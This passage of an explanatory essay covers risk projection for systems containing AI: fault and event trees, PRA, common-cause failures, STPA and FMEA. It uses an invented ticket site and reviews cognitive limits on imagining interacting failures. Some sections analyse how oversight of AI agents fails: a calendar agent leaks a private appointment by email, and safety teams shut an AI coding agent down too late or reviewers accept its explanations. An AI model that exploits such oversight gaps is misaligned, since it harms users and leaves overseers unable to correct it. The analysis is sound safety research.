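# Projecting the risk of AI inside complex systems, and why people and simulations miss failures that interact

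## What it means to project the risk of a system that contains AI

A risk projection is an advance estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The methods come from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, and regulators now want something similar for AI. For example, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling and estimating systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these methods.

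AI is often one part of a larger system, such as a fleet of vehicles, a power grid, or a chain of software agents (programs that take actions as well as answer questions). In such systems, several failures can combine to cause serious harm. Critics say that human analysts and computer models both underestimate the risk from these combinations. This criticism needs testing, because Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving interactions out of an analysis can make the risk estimate too high as well as too low.

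### Risk as a list

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the engineering consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981), defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a table in which each line lists a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*).

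An older definition of risk multiplies likelihood by consequence to get a single number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this definition traditional on its *Level 3 PRA Project* page. Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million dollars and a certain loss of 1,000 dollars have the same product, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the table and use it to draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

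They also distinguish frequency from probability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A frequency is the result of repeated trials and can be counted. A probability expresses a state of knowledge, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses an international software standard's definition of a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or the inability to perform it within specified limits. A failure mode is one particular way in which a part, or the whole system, can fail. For example, failing to start and stopping after it has started are two failure modes of a pump.

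### An invented system to work on

The following system and all its numbers are invented. A company runs a website that sells train tickets. An AI agent monitors the site's performance and changes its settings: how many requests each server accepts, how long a server waits for the database before giving up, and how often it tries again. A second AI model reviews each change. A person then reads both the change and the review, and approves or rejects the change. Once a change is live, an automatic rollback system monitors the error rate for ten minutes and restores the old settings if the rate rises.

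The agent proposes about 5,000 changes a year. About 100 are bad, meaning they would lock customers out or corrupt bookings if nothing stopped them. The reviewing model, the person and the rollback are the safeguards, the checks or barriers that should stop an error from causing harm.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun, which is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded mall but is dangerous only in the mall.

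*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. The onboard software interpreted those signals as touchdown, as its engineers had intended, and shut down the engines, causing the craft to crash. The legs and the software had both performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

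*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes how the same thing could happen with a language model. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no single component appears to have failed.

Interacting failures are two or more failures, or normal behaviours, whose combination causes harm that none of them would cause alone. For example, on a quiet night the ticket site's agent might shorten the time that servers wait for the database. The change is harmless then, and it passes every safeguard. In the morning a big sale starts and the database slows down. The servers give up early and try again, and the extra attempts slow the database further until the site goes down. The rollback doesn't undo the change because it stopped monitoring it hours earlier.

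How fast such a failure unfolds depends on coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part forces a change in another. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to intervene, and it is half of the sociologist Charles Perrow's well-known theory of accidents. Air traffic control is designed to be loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues describe how it divides the sky into sectors with limited handoffs and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The ticket company could loosen its coupling by trying each new setting on one server first.

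Parts can also fail together without affecting one another. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they share a cause. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three newly fitted oil plugs. Spare engines protect an aircraft against the random failure of one, but they were little help against a maintenance mistake made on all three. The NRC glossary distinguishes common-cause failure from common-mode failure, in which the parts also fail in the same manner. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, reports that common-cause failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy to achieve high reliability.

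### Two calculations

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and all 20 must work. Suppose too that the steps are independent, so that a failure in one does not alter the chance of failure in another. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Almost one run in five fails, although every step looks excellent when tested alone.

The second calculation is for safeguards. A bad change harms the ticket site's customers only if the reviewing model passes it, the person approves it and the rollback fails to undo it. Let each of them miss one bad change in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that a bad change gets past all three is

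0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Independence matters far more in the second calculation than in the first. If whatever breaks one step of the chain tends to break others, the failures fall in fewer runs, and the chain succeeds more than 82% of the time. Its success rate could be as high as 99%, or as low as 80% if no two steps ever fail in the same run. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore gives a result close to the worst case for a chain.

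Safeguards are less effective when their failures cluster. If all three miss the same bad changes, one bad change in ten causes harm, which is 100 times the one in 1,000 found by multiplying their miss rates. The true figure can also be below one in 1,000 if each safeguard is good at catching what the others miss. An analyst who assumes independence may therefore slightly overestimate the risk of a long chain and greatly underestimate the risk of layered safeguards.

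### Fault trees, event trees and PRA

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough; an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Mohindra (2002), in *Probabilistic Fault Tree Analysis*, uses a scrubber, a device that cools and cleans hot gas, with illustrative probabilities:

```
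Scrubber fails (OR)
|-- booster fan fails                     0.09
|-- both quench pumps fail (AND)          0.08 x 0.07 = 0.0056
|-- feedwater pump fails                  0.06
|-- both circulation pumps fail (AND)     0.05 x 0.04 = 0.0020
|-- filter fails                          0.03
```

Each line is a cut set, a set of events that is enough to cause the accident. The chance that at least one of the five cut sets occurs is about 0.177. Adding their probabilities gives 0.188. Analysts often use this shortcut, which overestimates the chance because it counts cases where two cut sets occur together twice.

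The paired pumps add very little to the total only because the tree treats their failures as independent. A fault tree can also represent a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops both pumps, if someone thinks of it. Mohindra's rule is that such a cause must go into the tree as a separate event. If a power cut has a probability of 0.01 (a figure added here for illustration), the chance of losing both quench pumps nearly triples, from 0.0056 to about 0.0155.

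An event tree works forwards from one initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. On the ticket site, the initiating event is a bad change, which happens 100 times a year. Harm occurs only on the path where all three safeguards miss the change. If the misses are independent, the projection is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 harmful changes a year, or one every ten years. If the safeguards all miss the same changes, the projection is ten a year.

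Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, combines the two kinds of tree. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts specify the outcome to prevent, identify the initiating events and estimate how often each occurs. Event trees trace what follows, and fault trees give the chance that each protective system fails. The analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome. They use factors such as training and procedures to estimate human error separately. For inputs they know only roughly, they use Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values to produce a spread of answers instead of one. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this purpose.

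Leveson has little faith in the results. She argues in her column that most such assessments cover only random hardware failures and assume that these are independent. She adds that in hundreds of accident reports, virtually every system had an assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen. This is strong testimony about accidents, but accident reports leave out systems that ran safely as projected, so they cannot show how often projections are wrong. The NRC describes a different approach to independence, in which analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once. The dispute is partly about how well analysts can find those problems.

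### Why combinations are hard to list

Suppose 30 conditions on the ticket site can each be present or absent, such as a sale, a slow database, a new reviewing model, or an approver at the end of a shift. Thirty conditions make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and 2³⁰, or about a billion, complete combinations. Testing every complete combination at one per second would take 34 years.

Thirty is a small number for a real system. Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Most combinations in any system are harmless and many cannot occur, but nobody knows beforehand which few matter. These counts therefore measure how much there is to search, not how dangerous the system is.

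The number of possible correlations between a risk model's parameters grows in the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

Kaplan and Garrick answered the objection that every list of scenarios is incomplete by adding a category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. One piece of evidence is always available: no such scenario has happened yet. People can then debate a number instead of a vague worry, but they can't tell from that number what to fix.

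### What AI adds

Classical PRA assumes that analysts can broadly identify the failure modes in advance. For an ordinary component, they can start from a written specification. A machine-learned component has training examples instead, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, and no set of examples covers every possible input. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, even though no part of it was broken.

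A model's behaviour also changes with context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work in which accuracy on maths problems dropped significantly when the problem description included irrelevant information. A figure such as "misses one bad change in ten" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of cases. The ticket site's reviewing model might do much better than that on short, plain changes and much worse on long ones with a lot of irrelevant detail.

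It is also difficult to split such a system into parts and give each its own failure rate. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical framework for estimating AI risk continually, infers the risk of each component from the system's visible behaviour. The framework accounts only indirectly for interactions among AI systems, people and their surroundings, and these interactions can limit how reliably it traces risk to a component.

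Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that engineers must retest whatever a change affects. For example, if a supplier replaces the ticket site's reviewing model, engineers need to measure the miss rate again, because the earlier figure was for the old model.

Finally, one model often does several jobs. Suppose the agent and the reviewing model on the ticket site are copies of the same model with different instructions. The reviewer may well miss the same faults that the agent missed. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their separate reliabilities was invalid. The review would still catch some errors, but the figure of one in 1,000 would no longer be justified.

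### The order of the steps

For the ticket site, a projection proceeds in this order:

1. Draw the system and decide what belongs in it. The database and the morning sale may matter as much as the agent.
2. List what can go wrong, including combinations in which every part works as designed.
3. Test for failures that are rare or that need several conditions at once.
4. Combine the probabilities, allowing for safeguards that miss the same changes.
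5. Measure how errors spread between the AI agents, for example when the reviewing model accepts the agent's mistaken account of a change.
6. Simulate the whole site, and look for what the simulation leaves out.
7. Ask experts for estimates where tests and simulations run out.
8. Compare the projection with the outages that actually occur, and correct it.

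## Drawing the system and deciding what belongs in it

A projection can cover only what its diagram includes. Suppose the ticket company draws the agent, the reviewing model, the approver and the rollback, but leaves out the database and the morning sale. The company cannot predict at any later step the outage that follows a harmless-looking change made at night, because the diagram is missing two of the causes.

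The first task is therefore to set a boundary and map how the parts, people and organisations inside it affect one another. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary around whatever the system's owners can at least partly control. Everything else is the environment, which can still affect the system. For the ticket company, the servers, the approver's shifts and the marketing team's choice of when to start a sale are inside. The supplier of the reviewing model is outside, but it can change the model.

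Software engineers usually draw diagrams of how data moves between programs. In a 2024 article about their methods, reliability engineers at Google explain why these diagrams are a poor guide to hazards. A diagram with more than 100 nodes doesn't show where to start looking. It also leaves out what each part is responsible for and which interactions are safe in some conditions but unsafe in others.

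### Are some accidents unavoidable?

If Charles Perrow was right, no diagram of certain systems will ever be complete enough. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several failures interacted in a way nobody had anticipated. Perrow argued that complex interaction and tight coupling together make some accidents unavoidable. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot follow at the time. Good management does not remove either property. Where the possible damage was catastrophic, Perrow favoured radically redesigning the technology or, failing that, giving it up.

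Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on this work, describes organisations that carried out complex, risky operations under time pressure and at their best made almost no errors. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay, lists the traits that researchers credit for this record, including several independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger to act at once, constant training, and learning from near misses.

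The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons, and uncovered near-accidents unknown to outsiders. In *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the same research, he argues that adding redundant safety devices to a highly complex organisation often produces hidden common-mode failures. He also argues that members' narrow interests limit how much the organisation learns from its accidents and near-accidents.

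The two theories differ most sharply on redundancy. High-reliability researchers would expect the ticket site's reviewing model and approver to make the system more reliable, while Sagan would look for reasons both might miss the same change.

No US weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but that doesn't settle the argument, because one side can credit good safeguards and the other luck. Air traffic control's good record is weak evidence against Perrow because the system's designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the findings of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

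Perrow's argument implies that any list of scenarios will miss some accidents, although an analyst can still judge from a system's structure how prone it is to them. The argument does not give a rate, and an "unavoidable" accident can still have a very low annual risk. One with a one-in-1,000 chance each year, for example, is almost certain to happen within 10,000 years. If the high-reliability researchers are right, risk depends heavily on training, staffing and who has the authority to stop work. A projection is then possible, but it has to include those conditions and holds only while they stay the same. On either view, the diagram has to include people and organisations as well as machines.

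### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for drawing a system in this way. She treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken.

Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome the owners consider unacceptable. For the ticket company, the losses might be that customers cannot buy tickets and that bookings disappear. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as live settings that cannot handle a busy morning. The site can be in that state all night without losing a sale, which gives engineers hours to notice. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the live settings must always be able to handle the heaviest traffic the company expects.

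Next, analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on the system and what information comes back.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Sets approval rules, staffing and the rollback's ten-minute limit | Outage reports |
| Approver | Approves or rejects each change | The change and the reviewing model's report |
| Agent | Proposes changes and applies approved ones | Response times and error rates |
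| Rollback | Restores the old settings | Error rate, for ten minutes after a change |

Google's engineers check each controller against four conditions from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and a way to observe that thing's state. The rollback can observe the state of what it controls for only ten minutes. The operations manager hears about outages but not about how long the approver spends on each change.

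In the third step, analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the rollback's action of restoring the old settings, these are:

- **Not providing it:** the rollback leaves a setting in place that is overloading the database.
- **Providing it:** the rollback removes a setting that was keeping the site up during a sale.
- **Wrong time or order:** the rollback acts after the servers' repeated attempts have already swamped the database.
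- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long:** the rollback stops when only half the servers have their old settings back.

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen or why a correct one might not work. Carlucci and colleagues use four guiding questions for this. Applied to an overload that the rollback fails to end, they give these scenarios:

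1. *The feedback is correct but the decision is wrong.* Pages load very slowly, but the rollback reacts only to errors.
2. *The feedback is wrong, late or missing.* The sale starts hours after the rollback stopped monitoring.
3. *The action does not get through.* The network is so busy that the command to restore the settings never reaches the servers.
4. *The action gets through but does not work.* The servers return to their old settings, but the backlog of requests keeps the database overloaded.

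When the sale starts after monitoring has ended, nothing is broken, so the remedy is a new requirement, such as that the rollback keeps monitoring each change until the site has been through a busy period.

The approver's row in the table points to another hazard that can arise without any part breaking. At 5,000 changes a year, the approver sees about 14 a day and, with four hours a day for the job, can spend about 17 minutes on each. If the agent starts proposing three times as many changes, each gets less than six minutes. The approver is still following the rules and the agent is working well, but the assumption that the approver misses only one bad change in ten was based on the lighter workload.

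Google had a similar problem with feedback in 2021. One of its programs lowers the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program worked as designed, but it received a figure for a critical service's usage that was too low, so it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice that it was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

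The engineers use this incident to show how STPA draws attention to feedback, which they say teams often understand less well than control actions. They report that analyses taking weeks of engineering time each have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages. This is good evidence that the method finds problems worth fixing, but it doesn't show how many of the scenarios would have happened or how many outages the analysts failed to foresee.

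### Comparison with FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Analysts list how each part can fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a priority number. For example, the ticket site's reviewing model might pass a bad change. If analysts score that failure 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection on ten-point scales, its priority number is 120.

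FMEA works well for finding weak parts, but the night-time change has no obvious row in the table because no part fails. A careful analyst could add a row for "setting unsuitable at peak load", but the procedure does little to prompt this. In STPA, by contrast, the analyst has to ask when each action would be unsafe. Both methods still depend on what the analysts can imagine.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. They counted the software safety requirements each group wrote down, which are related to hazards but are not the same thing.

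| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. But the three shares add up to 100%, so each measures a method's portion of all the requirements the groups wrote down, not the fraction of the necessary requirements it found. STPA also took longer, and per minute of work its lead over FMEA falls from about 36% to about 10%. The study had only three group reports per method, all written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

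Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel-brake system. Leveson's team found hazards that a standard aviation safety process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This supports the claim that STPA finds different hazards, although Leveson is also the method's developer.

A longer list is not necessarily more complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that a proper test would compare the causes analysts identified with the hazards that occurred over a system's lifetime, which is difficult in practice. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Analysts can use it to show that the approver's workload matters, but someone still has to measure how the miss rate changes with that workload.

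### STPA applied to AI agents

Analysts have recently begun to apply STPA to systems that contain AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts that help analysts connect the characteristics of AI to each point in a control loop. They stress that an AI system can create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Their work covers a simple control system and leaves systems with multiple AI agents for later work.

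*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. Its user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from passing one tool's output to another, even though each tool works correctly and no attacker is involved.

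Doshi and colleagues listed everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and what loss would follow if the agent violated that value. They derived requirements from these losses and turned them into rules for software outside the agent to enforce. For example, private details must not reach the email tool without the user's permission, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. They then built a formal model of the system and had a program check every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The result applies to the model and not yet to a working agent, and it depends on correct labels. If a tool labelled a private appointment as public, the rule would let its details reach the email tool without permission.

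Carlucci and colleagues analysed a larger system, an AI coding agent working inside the company that develops it. They based their generic company on public documents from AI developers. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. Even if no part is broken, this could happen because the warning waits in a queue, or because the team recognises the danger but its approval procedure takes too long.

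They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work and machines' output can add up to harm. One pattern they found is gradual drift, in which staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards in the same way, so the same problems can eventually pass through all of them. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The ticket site's approver could do the same, even with more time for each change.

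Carlucci and colleagues lacked the operational data to confirm that any of these candidate hazards occur, and they declined to rank them because a ranking would look more precise than the evidence allowed. They also acknowledged that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards.

They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, and this kind of help brings its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. It identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that skews the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A company that uses such a tool to project risk may need to include the tool in its system diagram.

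### Where an organisation's view and control end

STPA works best when the analysts can find out who controls what, which is harder when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that binds all the interacting agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the framework for the Australian government and published it in August 2026.

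| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example for the ticket company | Who can act on the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | Its agent and reviewing model | The company |
| Federated | Several organisations under shared rules | A booking platform where rail companies' agents trade seats | The company and whoever runs the shared rules |
| Open | No central authority | Unknown customers' agents that search for and buy tickets | The company, plus collective action such as shared standards |

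Risks accumulate from one tier to the next. A company on a shared booking platform still has the risks of its own agents, and it also faces partners whose incentives differ from its own and whose systems it cannot inspect. In the open tier, it may not even know who operates an agent.

The ticket company's ability to project risk shrinks in the same way. It can log every change its own agent makes and measure how many bad ones the reviewing model misses. On a shared platform, it would need partners to provide comparable records. It can measure and limit the requests that unknown buying agents send to its servers, but it cannot test those agents beforehand or count on them to keep behaving as they have.

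Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can put a system in the wrong tier without noticing. A ticket website built for human customers seems to involve only the company's own agents. Once customers start sending their own agents, the system includes agents the company does not govern, even though the company has changed nothing. If thousands of these agents retry failed purchases at the same moment, the site could face a load that no human crowd would produce.

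### The fit between AI, people and organisation

Even a complete diagram can lead to a poor estimate if the calculation ignores how well its parts work together. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed a selection of standards, textbooks and papers on risk evaluation. They found no risk equation with an explicit term for the fit between an AI system, its human operators and the organisation around them. They propose adding one to Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios (*s*), likelihoods (*f*) and consequences (*c*):

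R = STA × {(*s*, *f*, *c*)}

STA, or socio-technical alignment, is a number greater than 0 and no higher than 2. It is below 1 when a good fit reduces the risk and above 1 when a poor fit increases it. The value would depend on factors such as how clearly the AI system's limits are explained, how well trained the operators are, and how strong the organisation's safety culture is.

Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The designers then add one component to monitor the AI model and another to check its input data. In a conventional event tree, these additions reduce the number of missed warnings and therefore the risk. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions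 could also increase the risk, because operators may not understand the new monitor or know what to do when it disagrees with the AI model.

The concern is sound, but the equation expresses it poorly. Flehmig and colleagues say that the multiplication sign stands for "interaction" but do not define how it changes each scenario. If it means ordinary multiplication, a poor fit can at most double the risk. But on the ticket site, an overworked approver who misses half of all bad changes instead of one in ten would raise the projection fivefold, from 0.1 harmful changes a year to 0.5, even if the misses were independent.

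Adding the new variable could also count the same factors twice, because conventional PRA already uses training and procedures to estimate human error. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can capture such factors indirectly, and that their example does not formally validate the new variable. The analyst could more directly change the probabilities on the affected branches of the event tree, and then see which safeguard the workload weakens and by how much.

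### Signs that the boundary is too tight

One sign that a boundary leaves out too much is a diagram that shows two safeguards as unconnected boxes although they depend on the same network, database or model. Shared resources are easy to overlook because nobody sends them messages. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents across business functions deliberately, but employees' agents may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A diagram that shows only direct messages would miss those links. It is just as easy to leave electricity out of a diagram of a driverless taxi fleet and notice the omission only after a power cut like San Francisco's in 2025.

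When the diagram leaves out a supplier, the effects of that supplier's changes tend to look unexplained. If the reviewing model's miss rate jumps although the company has changed nothing, the supplier may have updated the model. The diagram should show who can change the model and how the company would find out.

If the drawing gives a person an error rate but no number of cases per day, it leaves out their workload. The ticket site's approver needs both, along with the other duties that compete for the same hours. It also helps to ask who sets each rule. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but nobody named as responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date. They also found an official with the power to extend an AI model's use before a full audit, but no named counterpart with the power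 to restrict it. Such people may exist inside the companies. An analyst with inside access should be able to name them, and if not, the gap is itself a finding.

A tight boundary can also make the projected risk too high. A diagram without the help desk omits the staff who might hear from angry customers and reverse a bad change within minutes. But Carlucci and colleagues kept their boundary at the edge of the company because including losses to society as a whole would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. The ticket company can similarly leave the national power grid off the diagram but include the site's power supply and what happens when it fails.

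## Listing what can go wrong, and why people miss combinations

Once it has a diagram, the ticket company needs a list of the ways its site can fail. The simplest way to get one is to ask a few engineers to study the diagram and imagine what could go wrong. They will soon think of a crashed server, or an approver who is off sick. The night-time change that brings the site down in the morning is much harder to imagine, because someone has to picture a shorter waiting time, a sale, a slow database and the servers' repeated attempts, work out how each affects the others over several hours, and then judge how likely the whole sequence is.

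Psychologists have tested most of these steps separately. People made large errors in many of the tests, even though the tasks were far simpler than a ticket site.

### Keeping several things in mind

In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) ran nine experiments with 313 people in total. Participants watched an animated ball bounce around until it vanished, then imagined the rest of its motion and judged when it would hit the ground. Their answers were close to the truth with one ball but much less accurate with two balls bouncing at different rhythms. A computer model that moved one ball at a time fitted the answers better than one that moved both at once, which suggests that people can imagine only about one moving object at a time.

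Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four objects, according to Harvard University's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*. People can follow about that many objects when they can see them, and *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* gives a typical figure of four. Balaban and Ullman's participants also did far better when both balls stayed visible. They improved only slightly when the two hidden balls moved in tandem, and an offer of money made no difference. Ullman adds that people don't feel the limit, because they have the impression that they can imagine several things moving at once. An engineer who is sure of having thought through a whole outage may therefore have imagined only one part of it changing.

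A second limit concerns relationships between variables rather than motion. Two variables interact, in the statistical sense, when the effect of one depends on the other. On the ticket site, a shorter waiting time is harmless on a quiet night but harmful during a sale, which is a two-way interaction. If it does harm during a sale only when the database is also slow, the interaction is three-way. It becomes four-way if the harm also depends on whether the servers try again twice or ten times, and five-way if it also depends on whether the rollback is still monitoring.

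Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions between variables and asked them to finish incomplete written descriptions of the graphs. The researchers chose problems that were hard to break into smaller pieces. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance.

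A typical comment at the four-way level was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Halford is concerned that overloaded people in real workplaces may switch to a simplified version of the problem that leaves out some factors. They would still produce a list, but on the ticket site it might include "sale overloads database" without mentioning the waiting time that made the overload possible.

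Both limits apply to what one person can work out in their head. With paper, software and colleagues, engineers routinely analyse systems with thousands of variables by splitting them into modules and thinking about one module at a time. This works as long as the modules barely affect each other. It is least helpful for interacting failures, which the ticket company most needs help with, because in those cases the modules affect each other too much to be analysed separately.

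### Feedback and delay

The morning outage also contains a loop. Slow responses make the servers try again, and the extra attempts make the responses slower. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used a board game about selling beer to study how people handle such loops. Four players ran a supply chain as a team, acting as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player filled incoming orders and decided how much to order from the next player up the chain. Deliveries took several weeks. The team aimed to keep its total cost low. A case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and a case of unfilled orders cost a dollar.

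Customers bought four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on, and nothing else outside the chain changed. Even so, orders swung up and down, and the swings grew along the chain. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. On average, teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. That comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by running the same game many times on a computer.

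The same rule, with settings fitted to each player, also described most of the players' decisions well:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 0 ignores each order until it arrives. The average β was 0.34, and only five of 44 players had a value above two-thirds. One factory manager with β = 0 ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of that beer arrived. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the unwanted stock later reached 69 cases.

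After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week. They blamed customers for swings that their own orders had created, and many thought a better forecast of demand would have helped. Only the retailers had seen the real demand, so the other players had to guess.

The results come from 11 of 48 games, because Sterman discarded those in which players had made too many bookkeeping mistakes. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so leaving them out probably made players look better than they were. The rules also put players under time pressure and barred teammates from conferring. But in an earlier Sterman experiment, people who played alone with full information and no time limit also neglected the pending effects of their earlier decisions.

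Engineers who make the same mistake on the ticket site will list "exceptionally busy sale", an event outside the system, and ask the marketing team for better forecasts. They may never separately list the servers' repeated attempts, which turn a busy sale into an outage.

People have trouble even without loops or delays. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus. Almost all could read off when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%), but far fewer could work out when the store was fullest or emptiest. Finding when it was fullest takes no arithmetic, because the store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross.

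| Version of the task | Participants | Correct on when the store was fullest | Correct on when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, 30 minutes | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers, 12 minutes | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Written sentences, 12 minutes | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| Story about a store, a bathtub or two cars | 47 | 28% | 26% |
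| Free to leave early once all answers were right (first attempt) | 32 | 16% | 13% |

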